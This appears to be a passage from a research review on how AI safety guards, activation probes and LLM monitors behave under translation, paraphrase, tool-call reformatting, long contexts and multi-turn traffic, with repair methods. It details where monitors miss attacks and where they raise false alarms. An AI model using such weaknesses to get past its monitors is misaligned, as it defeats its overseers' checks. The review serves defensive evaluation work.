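Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest two causes for the guards that did change their verdicts. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's history or reasoning repeats most of the English request. Translation raised TS-Guard's flip rate by 4.1 points on these steps and by 2.4 on the rest, which would fit a guard that reacts to a mismatch between the Turkish request and the agent's English version of it. AgentDoG shows the opposite pattern, with a rise of 2.4 points where the agent repeats the request and 7.2 where it does not. This looks more like treating foreign-language requests as suspicious in themselves. The researchers had predicted that flips would concentrate on steps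 without a repetition, and they came up with the mismatch explanation only after seeing the data. If it is right, part of TS-Guard's sensitivity comes from the design of the experiment, because an agent that reasoned in the user's language would produce no mismatch.

Training data can cause a guard to flag text because of the language it is in. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard for user prompts, describes an early version that its developers trained on translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. That version flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

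### A study with much higher flip rates

In November 2025, Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm reported far greater sensitivity to paraphrase in *Guarding the Meaning*. They tested six guards on AI responses instead of user requests. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. It then rephrased each answer several times and discarded the versions it judged to differ in meaning.

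Each guard gives a response a safety score from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos counted an answer as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases landed on the other side of the threshold. They grouped the answers by the score that the guard gave to the original:

| Guard | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
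| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Between 36% and 75% of the confidently unsafe answers flipped, whereas the figure in LinguaGuardBench was only 1.4 points. Much of the gap comes from the two studies' different counting methods.

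### Any flip or the average flip

Suppose each paraphrase of an answer has a 5% chance of flipping the verdict, independently of the others. The share of answers with at least one flip among n paraphrases is then

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If a guard has a 5% chance of changing its verdict on each paraphrase, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip is 5% with one paraphrase, 23% with five, and 40% with ten. Pinneri and Louizos do not state how many paraphrases each answer had, so readers cannot convert their figures into an average flip rate. If there were ten, and they flipped independently, 36% to 75% would correspond to an average of about 4% to 13% per paraphrase. Real paraphrases of one answer probably tend to flip together, in which case the average would be higher.

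The same conversion works on LinguaGuardBench. Each of the six rewordings flipped between 4.6% and 6.4% of TS-Guard's verdicts. The share of steps where at least one rewording flipped the verdict is at least 6.4%, if the rewordings always affect the same steps, and at most 35%, if no two affect the same step. The same verdicts could therefore be reported with a headline figure of 1.4 points or 35%.

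Part of that difference comes from the placebo, which the Qualcomm study lacks. Adding a stray space flips 4.5% of TS-Guard's verdicts. At that rate, ten independent edits would flip the verdict at least once on 37% of the steps. The Qualcomm figures therefore include an unknown amount of noise.

The average is the better measure for benign transformations, because a message normally arrives in one form. Counting any flip suits deliberate evasion better, because someone can keep trying until a version gets through, but the result then has to include the number of attempts.

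### Why unsafe verdicts flip more often than safe ones

The contrast between unsafe and safe answers in the Qualcomm table could arise even if guards are not especially fragile on harmful content. Suppose a guard ignores the text and labels 1% of answers unsafe at random. When it scores a paraphrase, 99% of its unsafe verdicts flip to safe, but only 1% of its safe verdicts flip to unsafe. Real guards do better than this, but when most answers are safe, random variation in their scores also tends to make unsafe verdicts flip at a higher rate than safe ones.

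Most of the answers seem to have been safe. A flip rate of 0.06% requires a group of at least about 1,500 answers, while the rates for the confidently unsafe groups could come from much smaller ones. The 35.7% could be 5 of 14, and the 53.1% could be 17 of 32. Percentages from groups that small would be very uncertain.

The groups are also based on the guard's own scores, not on correct labels. Some of the confidently unsafe answers may have been harmless, in which case a flip to safe corrects a mistake. She et al. separated such corrections from new errors when they added documents to guards' prompts, but the Qualcomm flip rates count both.

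Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning of the original. Pinneri and Louizos checked their filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, 64% were close in meaning. A confidence requirement strict enough to raise this above 90% also rejected more than 90% of the genuine paraphrases. In one of their examples, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score from the larger Llama Guard 3 rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence lets authorised people in, so a different verdict may well be right.

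Poor paraphrases don't explain all the failures, because the guards also failed on simple sentences that people had written and checked. One guard scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, which classifies the second refusal as unsafe. Such failures were rare but extreme. The larger Llama Guard 3 gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average score of 0.96 across prompts, but after at least one prompt it scored the sentence 0.98 lower than a standard refusal.

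The low figures for safe answers hold only for plain paraphrases. When the researchers had the answers rewritten as Shakespearean English, legal prose, melodrama or pirate talk, the guards' verdicts flipped on between 6% and 49% of the answers they had confidently rated safe. Legal prose is common enough in real documents, but the results combine all four styles, so they don't give a separate rate for it.

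Two further differences probably contribute to the gap between the studies. Rewriting a response changes the text that the guard judges, whereas rewriting a request changes only one of several inputs, and one that Gemini, at least, can do without. The Qualcomm guards are also older and have at most 9 billion parameters. Neither study ran the other's guards, so how much these differences matter is unknown. Pinneri and Louizos used their paraphrases to train the guards to score more consistently.

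### General-purpose models as judges of responses

Newer tests of paraphrased and translated responses mostly use general-purpose models as judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a paired safety test. GPT-4o mini answered 300 questions asking for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for decisions about people, and another 56 about violence, crime and similar topics. Google Translate turned every question and answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. GPT-4o mini also wrote ten variants of each of the first 300 answers.

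Six models then judged whether each answer was safe. The table shows how often a model gave the same judgment across versions, followed by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Judge | Advice, six languages | Advice, paraphrases | Violence and crime, six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% (0.46) | 78% (0.34) | 95% (0.80) |
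| GPT-4o mini | 100% (undefined) | 99% (0.13) | 85% (0.50) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% (0.58) | 85% (0.65) | 94% (0.76) |
| Command A | 99% (0.09) | 98% (0.08) | 95% (0.37) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% (0.51) | 98% (0.49) | 97% (0.79) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% (0.29) | 98% (0.63) | 95% (0.75) |

The two measures can rank the judges in opposite orders. Claude Haiku's verdicts on advice agreed least often across languages, but its alpha was the highest. Command A's verdicts agreed 99% of the time, but its alpha was near zero because it gave almost every answer the same verdict. A judge that called 99% of answers safe at random would give matching verdicts on 98% of repeats. GPT-4o mini gave all the advice the same verdict in every language, so its alpha is undefined. A low flip rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness when nearly everything in the data has the same label.

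Alpha was higher for violence and crime than for advice with every judge for which the two can be compared, so verdicts on obvious harm seem to survive translation better than verdicts on harm that is a matter of judgement. In one case, Gemini rated a piece of advice unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, but accepted the English original, which also lacked one.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of form as cleanly as LinguaGuardBench does. It has no placebo, and the judges ran at default settings, which usually include some randomness. The paraphrase prompt also asked for one variant with a stronger endorsement and another with a more cautious endorsement. Cautious financial advice may be safer than confident advice, so a judge that treats them differently is not necessarily wrong.

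*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested how mixed-language text affects judgments of quality rather than safety. Four models chose the better of two answers to each of 419 instructions, with the whole comparison in English, in Chinese or in a mixture of both. The translating model had to keep every mistake in the answers, because correcting the worse one would have changed the right choice. Switching from English to Chinese flipped 11.1% to 14.4% of the verdicts, and switching to the mixture flipped 10.7% to 12.9%.

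Yin had no placebo, but swapping the order of the two answers gives a rough idea of how unstable the judges were in general. The swap alone changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's choices in English, almost as many as the 14.2% that changed in Chinese. Language still had its own effect, since all four judges were 1.6 to 6.0 points less accurate in Chinese and in the mixture. When Yin offered them the same answer in both languages, they mostly called it a tie and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so they did not simply favour English.

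A prompted model's verdicts also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewriting the safety policy in the prompt flipped the pass/fail verdict on 2.9% to 7.4% of items. Adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Editing a policy document may therefore change as many verdicts as starting to serve users in another language.

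### Specialised guards on translated responses

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is the main resource for specialised guards. Its test contains 29,000 prompts with AI responses, which the team made by translating an English set into 16 other languages. Each translation keeps the label of its English original. To check these labels, speakers of each language labelled samples of both versions. The majority labels for the original and the translation agreed almost perfectly (alpha of 0.94), but the annotators agreed with one another only moderately (0.46). So translation rarely changed the label, even though people often disagreed about what the label should be.

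Kumar and colleagues report one score per guard for all languages together. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) breaks the results on PolyGuard's responses down by language. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Guard | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 69.7 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 46.8 |
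| WildGuard, 7B | 74.5 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 44.4 |
| NemoGuard, 8B | 76.9 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B (strict) | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 |

WildGuard, trained on English data, loses 30 points in Arabic but only 3 in Spanish. Llama Guard 4 does worse than its predecessor in every language here, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Arabic. Qwen3Guard loses less than 3 points in any of them, so purpose-built guards need not be sensitive to language, though the agent guards in LinguaGuardBench might suggest otherwise.

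F1 scores don't show what kind of error increased. WildGuard may miss more harmful Arabic responses, flag more harmless ones, or both, and an operator would respond differently in each case. A steady score like Qwen3Guard's also doesn't prove that individual verdicts are stable.

Evidence on mixed-language text is even more limited. Kumar and colleagues tested guards on harmful prompts that switch between languages within a sentence. MD-Judge's F1 score fell from 91 on the English versions to 50 on the mixed-language ones, while Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 80 and PolyGuard's largest loss was around 10 points. However, the study tested the guards on user prompts, not AI responses.

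Some newer benchmarks avoid translation. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated requests and responses directly in each of 13 language settings from local AI regulations, because translated text can lose local expressions and cultural meaning. This makes the content more realistic, but the cases are no longer paired across languages, so if a guard does worse in Korean than in French, the Korean cases may be harder.

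There is little paired evidence on how guards handle translated AI responses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested no specialised guards on the responses, Yin's judges did not assess safety, and the PolyGuard results give scores for whole languages instead of verdicts on matched items. A better test could use PolyGuard's data, which contains the same responses in 17 languages. Researchers would need to compare each guard's verdicts item by item, report false positives and misses separately, and run a placebo in every language.

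## Held-out tests and deployment reports: probes and language-model monitors

The paired experiments on guards changed one thing, such as the syntax of a tool call, and kept the rest of the input fixed. A held-out test runs a monitor on a kind of traffic absent from its training data, such as much longer conversations or other tools, so content and form change together. This is closer to deployment, but if the error rate rises, the cause could be the new wording, the new topics or harder cases. Most of the evidence on activation probes comes from held-out tests, because the paired experiments covered only monitors that read text.

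### Harm or phrasing?

Probes that are almost perfect on familiar data can miss most harmful prompts from other sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on seven open models to distinguish one collection of harmful prompts from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on unseen prompts from the same two collections, but caught only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was mostly over 95% accurate on the familiar data, so high accuracy there doesn't require detecting harm itself.

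To find out what such probes learn, the researchers trained others on AdvBench or HarmBench and had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, which is a benign transformation. These are the shares of harmless prompts that the probes flagged:

| Probe on | AdvBench, original phrasing | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, original phrasing | HarmBench, reworded |
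|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The prompts are harmless in every column, so the probes were reacting to phrasing. The training data made this shortcut likely because all the harmful prompts came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another. But Wang and colleagues did not reword the harmful prompts. Rewording may lower their scores too, and the probes would then miss attacks in the new phrasing.

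### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind trained its probes on more varied data, including harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 6.7% of such questions in the test at its chosen threshold. The simple probes had flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but it suggests that better training data prevents many of these false alarms.

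Length was the hardest change for most of the Gemini probes. The team trained them on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, made by adding public code repositories to requests. The harmless requests came from the short test set, and the added code doesn't change their label, so for them this is close to a benign transformation. The long attacks came from a separate set of harmful requests.

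The designs differ mainly in how they pool the scores of individual tokens. Averaging dilutes the evidence. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10 points above the rest, it raises the average of a 900,000-token prompt by only 0.001. An alternative from Anthropic, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, keeps a running average and uses its highest value:

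running average at token j = ½ · (score of token j) + ½ · (running average at token j − 1)

A short harmful passage now counts fully, but a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce one high value. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token in the average. The selected probe computes this weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

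The team set each probe's threshold on short, single-turn prompts and did not change it afterward. In the table, "flagged" refers to harmless prompts and "missed" refers to attacks. The harmless multi-turn conversations are about security and look as if they might turn malicious, but never do.

| Monitor | Short, flagged | Short, missed | Long, flagged | Long, missed | Multi-turn, flagged | Multi-turn, missed |
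|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Probe, attention over all tokens | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |
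| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 16.0% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 11.4% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 14.8% | 27.4% |

The plain average missed nearly every long attack. The window design found 97% of the same attacks, so the plain average had lost evidence that was still in the activations. Taking the highest running average had the opposite problem and flagged one in seven long harmless prompts.

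No design handled multi-turn conversations well, even though the probes' training data included some. The window probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many but flagged more of the harmless conversations. The difference in false positives is uncertain because every false-positive rate for multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so the test may have had only 61 harmless ones. In that case, Flash flagged 12 of them and the window probe 7.

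Kramár and colleagues conclude that distribution shift is still a difficult problem for both probes and language-model classifiers. Flash Lite's results support the conclusion about language models, since it missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. However, the Gemini 2.5 models are now old, and newer ones may handle long prompts better.

### Simulated tools, working tools and other people's data

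Agents add another kind of shift, because developers often train monitors on runs with simulated tools. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe scores every token and carries forward a compact summary of the conversation. It was trained on about a million labelled passages from agent runs. In some of the synthetic runs, the agent's commands ran on an isolated computer system. In others, a language model generated the tools' responses, which is cheaper but can produce inconsistent results in long sessions.

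The researchers trained one probe on each kind of run and tested both on the same material. They repeated this for the model that had generated the runs. The scores are partial AUROCs, which count only thresholds with a false-positive rate of up to 10%. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

| Test runs | Trained on the same kind | Trained on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Working tools | 0.903 | 0.892 |
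| Simulated tools | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Generated by Beam | 0.926 | 0.897 |
| Generated by DeepSeek V4.1 | 0.919 | 0.926 |

Training on simulated tools lowered performance on runs with working tools by only 0.012, and the confidence interval for the drop includes zero. Simulation was therefore a much better substitute for real data here than simulated replay was for fake-speech detectors. This may be partly because both kinds of run came from the same campaign and used the same program to simulate the user.

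Data from outside the campaign, with its unfamiliar users and tasks, lowered probe scores far more than unfamiliar tool responses did. A probe trained only on synthetic runs scored 0.698 on real deployment data and runs bought from vendors. A second probe, trained on about the same number of passages but from all three sources, scored 0.836 on that data. On synthetic runs, it scored only 0.007 lower than the first probe.

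Partial AUROC doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount, but Alfano and colleagues also report errors at a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that the probe trained on all sources would flag 5% of the harmless runs in a validation set.

| Source of test runs | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
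| Handshake (vendor) | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan (vendor) | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| SWE-chat, real coding sessions | – | 0.6% |

One threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate gave rates from 0.6% to 19.3%, depending on the traffic. The highest figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. The spread also doesn't prove that the probe reacts to form, because harmless runs from a company that specialises in attacking AI systems probably resemble misuse more than everyday programming does. Either way, an operator can't assume that a false-positive rate measured on one mixture of traffic will hold for another.

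The ranking of monitors also changed with the traffic. On long agent runs, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose model prompted to do the same job, caught 72.7%. On single harmful requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark, the probe caught 78.7% and Kimi caught 75.5%, but the probe flagged 5.7% of the harmless requests, compared with Kimi's 2.9%. The probe's large advantage therefore holds for the kind of material it was trained on. A language model labeled the agent runs, and when the researchers read passages from harmful runs that the probe had flagged but the model had labeled harmless, many looked harmful to them.

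### A false-alarm budget that didn't transfer

A threshold can fail even when a developer uses careful statistics to set it. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes on AgentDojo, the test environment with planted instructions. The probes read the activations of a small agent model, Qwen2.5-7B, just after it received a tool result containing a planted instruction, and predicted whether the agent would follow that instruction. A comparison monitor made the same prediction from the text.

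Gao used one set of user tasks to choose thresholds that should keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, with 95% confidence. On new tasks, the main probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases and the text monitor in 20.0%. Each case contains ten attempts at the same task and counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags even one harmless attempt. Gao set the thresholds by the same rule, so the rule doesn't explain the higher rates. If the new tasks had been like the old ones, the probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of raising so many false alarms.

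A stricter threshold, meant to give a 5% false-positive rate, kept false alarms low, but the probe and the text monitor each caught only 2 of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request caught none, despite an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. The text monitor raised two false alarms, both in tasks with Slack tools, for a false-positive rate of 14% in those tasks and 2.7% overall. Two alarms are far too few to show that Slack traffic is harder to monitor, but they show how an overall rate can hide a concentration of false alarms in one set of tools.

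### Language-model monitors on new tasks

Developers can also fine-tune a language model to classify content and then give it instructions for a different task. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen3 models to answer 1 or 0 when asked whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack. They then asked the models whether coding agents had secretly done something nobody requested. On this second task, the cyberattack training improved AUROC by 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did, although it included no such transcripts.

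Part of such a gain may come from practice at giving usable answers rather than from learning to recognise danger. In another test, the models had to detect whether an AI's written reasoning about a biology question also contained hidden work on a mathematics problem. Training them to classify film reviews as positive or negative helped a surprising amount. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's badly calibrated scores.

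Training on one task also had two side effects. A model trained to detect cyberattacks began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, even when instructed to look only for cyberattacks. When the researchers showed it conversations like those in its training data and asked whether the user was French, it answered yes for the harmful ones, though it had answered correctly before training. A developer who rewrites a monitor's policy but keeps the same traffic could easily run into this problem, and a test on unfamiliar transcripts would not reveal it.

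Martin and Roger trained a monitor with one version of the classification prompt and tested it with a paraphrase, and its performance did not change. Asking for "yes" or "no" instead of 1 or 0 made no difference either, and the trained model's answers agreed more closely across these formats than the untrained model's had. Individual verdicts may still have flipped, as they did in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, without changing overall performance. The researchers reworded only the monitor's instructions, not the transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show how the monitor would react to a change in what it reads.

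### The same record, a different question

The judgment a prompted monitor has to make can matter more than how much of the record it sees. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues contains about 6,200 agent runs with two kinds of misuse. In some runs, a user spreads a harmful goal over several requests that each look innocent. In others, a tool result contains a planted instruction. The table shows the AUROC of five monitors based on the model Gemma 4 26B.

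| What the monitor sees | What it judges | Split requests | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Everything so far | Intent behind the messages | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| Everything so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Quotations that a first model call selects | How suspicious the quotations are | 0.953 | 0.990 |
| User messages and tool results only | Probability of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 0.511 |

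The monitor that judges intent ranks first on split requests but is close to chance on planted instructions. Another monitor reads the same record but judges the agent's action, and it does well on both. In the planted-instruction test, the harmless runs also contain planted instructions, but the agent ignores them and finishes the user's task. The intent monitor scores the content of messages, so it finds the same alarming text in harmful and harmless runs, and its false-positive rate was at least 63% at every threshold. Mou and colleagues had suspected the same cause when GPT-4o blocked most of the harmless steps in AgentDojo.

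Judging actions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful runs up to the first harmful step, then had the agent refuse. These refusals do nothing unsafe, but they still mention the harmful plan. Monitors that judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of them with most of the models tested, at thresholds that kept false positives on ordinary harmless runs within 10%.

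The benchmark varies content much more than form. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' continuations and simulated their tools, and every run has the same file structure. A monitor that ranks first here could therefore rank lower on an agent that writes shell scripts.

### Monitors in service

Few published error rates exist for monitors in use, and most are overall figures. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind run systems in which a probe that needs little compute screens the traffic first and a language model examines only some of it. Kramár and colleagues confirm that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. But their error rates come from test sets they assembled partly from anonymised user traffic, not from the probes' performance in deployment. Anthropic's false-positive rate for Claude Code's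 auto mode does come from ordinary tool calls, but it is a single figure covering all of them.

The company Goodfire built a monitor that Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, has deployed to detect personal data and stop it from reaching outside providers. According to the notes to a podcast interview with Goodfire staff, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the monitor had to handle both English and Japanese. The developers could not train it on real customers' data, so it also had to transfer from synthetic examples to real ones. The notes give no error rates for either language.

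None of the held-out studies reports its main results by language or tool-call format. Kramár and colleagues break errors down by length and number of turns, and Alfano and colleagues by data source. Alfano and colleagues also compare simulated and working tools, which is close to a test of tool route, but they report ranking scores instead of errors at a fixed threshold. Gao's two Slack alarms are the only errors that any of these studies attributes to a particular set of tools.

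Operators could fill much of this gap without labelling anything. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the share that a monitor flags is close to its false-positive rate. An operator could compare that share between Turkish and English requests, or between JSON calls and shell commands. A difference would show where to run a paired test, using items from the operator's own logs. The test would still be needed to check whether form was the cause, since people may use shell commands for riskier work.

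## Training and preprocessing experiments on AI monitors: which repairs held up

A developer whose monitor reacts to form can change the monitor's input or the monitor itself. The repairs below are ordered roughly by how much they assume about the transformation, starting with those that assume the most. A parser needs the exact rule for undoing the transformation, while switching to a stronger model requires no knowledge of it. As with augmentation for fake-speech detectors, a repair is most useful if it also works on forms its developer did not prepare for, but few experiments on guards test this.

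### Converting tool calls back to JSON

Canonicalisation converts content to one standard form before the monitor reads it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger propose a parser of about forty lines that sits between the agent and the guard. It takes a Python or shell string, recovers the tool's name and arguments, and writes out the JSON call:

```
Agent writes:   execute_bash   {"command": "reserve-hotel --hotel Riverside"}
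Guard reads:    reserve_hotel  {"hotel": "Riverside"}
```

The guard then receives its original input and, apart from noise, returns its original verdict. This eliminates the rise of 21 to 47 percentage points in four specialised guards' false-positive rates. The result follows from the test's design, because the researchers had kept only steps that the parser could convert back exactly. The repair needs no retraining and works with any guard, including those the developer can reach only through a paid service. The guards' ordinary errors remain, so ShieldAgent would still block 40% of the benign AgentDojo steps.

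Real agent code often can't be reversed in this way. If a script searches for hotels, picks the cheapest and books it, the hotel's name isn't known until the script runs, so no parser can put it into a JSON call beforehand. Other commands, such as one that deletes a folder, may never have had a JSON version. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that their parser is no defence for arbitrary code. They also note that a shell command keeps the values of arguments but not their types, so a parser may need the tool's definition to tell the number 5 from the text "5".

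Demirkiran and Ernstberger link the parser to a principle from another 2026 paper, by Shawn Li and Yue Zhao, that a guard should judge an action by its effect rather than its string. A developer could take this further by running the guard when a script calls a tool, since every argument then has its final value, but the earlier part of the script will already have run. Demirkiran and Ernstberger executed no commands, so their experiment can't show how well this would work.

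### Translating before judging

The obvious counterpart for requests in other languages is to translate them into English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest this repair in their language study but do not test it. Judging roughly from their data, even a perfect translator might remove only a little over half of the specialised guards' extra flips. A request translated back into English is at best an English rewording of the original, and for these guards, rewording alone caused over 40% as many extra flips as translation into another language did.

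Real translators also make mistakes that can affect a guard's labels, as some of the study's Amharic versions showed. *CultureGuard* (2025), which describes a multilingual guard and its training data, treats this as a routine risk. Its developers translated English texts into other languages and back, then compared an English guard's labels for the originals and the back-translations. The share of texts whose label changed would be a useful estimate of how many flips translation alone causes.

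Little published evidence supports translation as a repair. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) puts a translation layer in front of a detector of harmful prompts and reports detection rates above 96% in five languages, which it attributes largely to that layer. But it compares the whole system with unprotected language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation. The task is also to catch deliberate attacks in user prompts, not to judge an agent's actions.

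A variant is to judge versions of the same content in several languages and take a vote. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested this with language models as judges on reasoning tasks unrelated to safety. Voting gave unstable results, and on two of the tests it did substantially worse than the unaided judge. Having the judge revise its answers based on the disagreements between languages worked better.

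The other possible repair that Demirkiran and Ernstberger mention is a separate threshold for each language. Going by their figures, this probably wouldn't be enough for TS-Guard. When the request was in Turkish, its false-positive rate rose by 2.8 points and its recall fell by 3.1 points. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so it can't reverse both changes.

Many developers instead train the guard in several languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes translating each harmful prompt together with a harmless counterpart, so that the guard does not learn to treat any language as a sign of harm. The developers held out 10% to 70% of each language's data for testing, with the largest shares from the languages with the least text. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into clusters and trains on 13 widely used ones, relying on similarities between languages to cover the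 rest. *MrGuard* (2025) tests this transfer on languages absent from its training, such as Hindi and Japanese, and reports that its performance dropped much less than other guards' did. Unlike a prompt classifier, an agent guard must also relate, for example, a Turkish request to tool calls and results in English.

### Training a guard to score paraphrases alike

Pinneri and Louizos used paraphrases to train guards as well as to test them. Their method needs no safety labels. They take an AI response and its paraphrases, compute the guard's safety score for each, choose one target p̂ for the whole set, and train the guard to move every score towards it:

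loss = (|p₁ − p̂| + |p₂ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n

The result depends heavily on the training target. Suppose a guard gives five versions of a harmful answer safety scores of 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.88 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.51, just above the 0.5 threshold for safe, so training towards the mean would train the guard to rate all five as safe. Pinneri and Louizos found that averaging produced very low flip rates but pushed scores upwards in this way, until some guards no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses that people have labelled for safety, fell slightly. Training towards the median had the same drawback.

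Their alternative, the skew-aware target, converts each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and checks whether the scores have a long tail on one side:

- If a few versions look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile.
- If a few look much less safe than the rest, it is the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th percentile.

In the example the target is 0.25, and the guard learns to reject all five versions. The rule mostly follows the majority, but leans slightly towards "unsafe" when the scores have no tail on either side. It uses no labels, so it cannot detect when the majority is wrong. A guard that accepts most versions of a harmful answer will therefore learn to accept the others too.

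With this target, the six guards' average flip rates fell by 44% to 81%, with a mean reduction of about 58%. These averages give equal weight to confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe answers, although the confidently safe ones probably far outnumber the others. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by about 1.6 percentage points on average, but a larger gain in consistency did not necessarily bring a larger gain in accuracy. The smaller ShieldGemma's flip rate fell by 81%, while its accuracy rose from 48.0% to 49.1%.

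The researchers then tested the trained guards on their four rewriting styles, such as legal prose and pirate talk, which the training had not included. They conclude that the gains carry over. These are the shares of answers for which at least one restyled version flipped the verdict:

| Guard | Confidently unsafe, before | After | Confidently safe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58.3% | 37.0% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
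| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 84.9% | 27.3% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 20.0% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 27.3% | 16.7% | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42.3% | 18.2% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 54.6% | 25.0% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

All six guards flipped less often on confidently unsafe answers, but three of them flipped more often on confidently safe ones. If we average the three groups, as Pinneri and Louizos did for ordinary paraphrases, flips on unseen styles fell by only about 25%, and the larger Granite Guardian got worse. An operator would notice the increase on safe answers most, because most traffic is harmless and each of these flips is likely to be a new false alarm.

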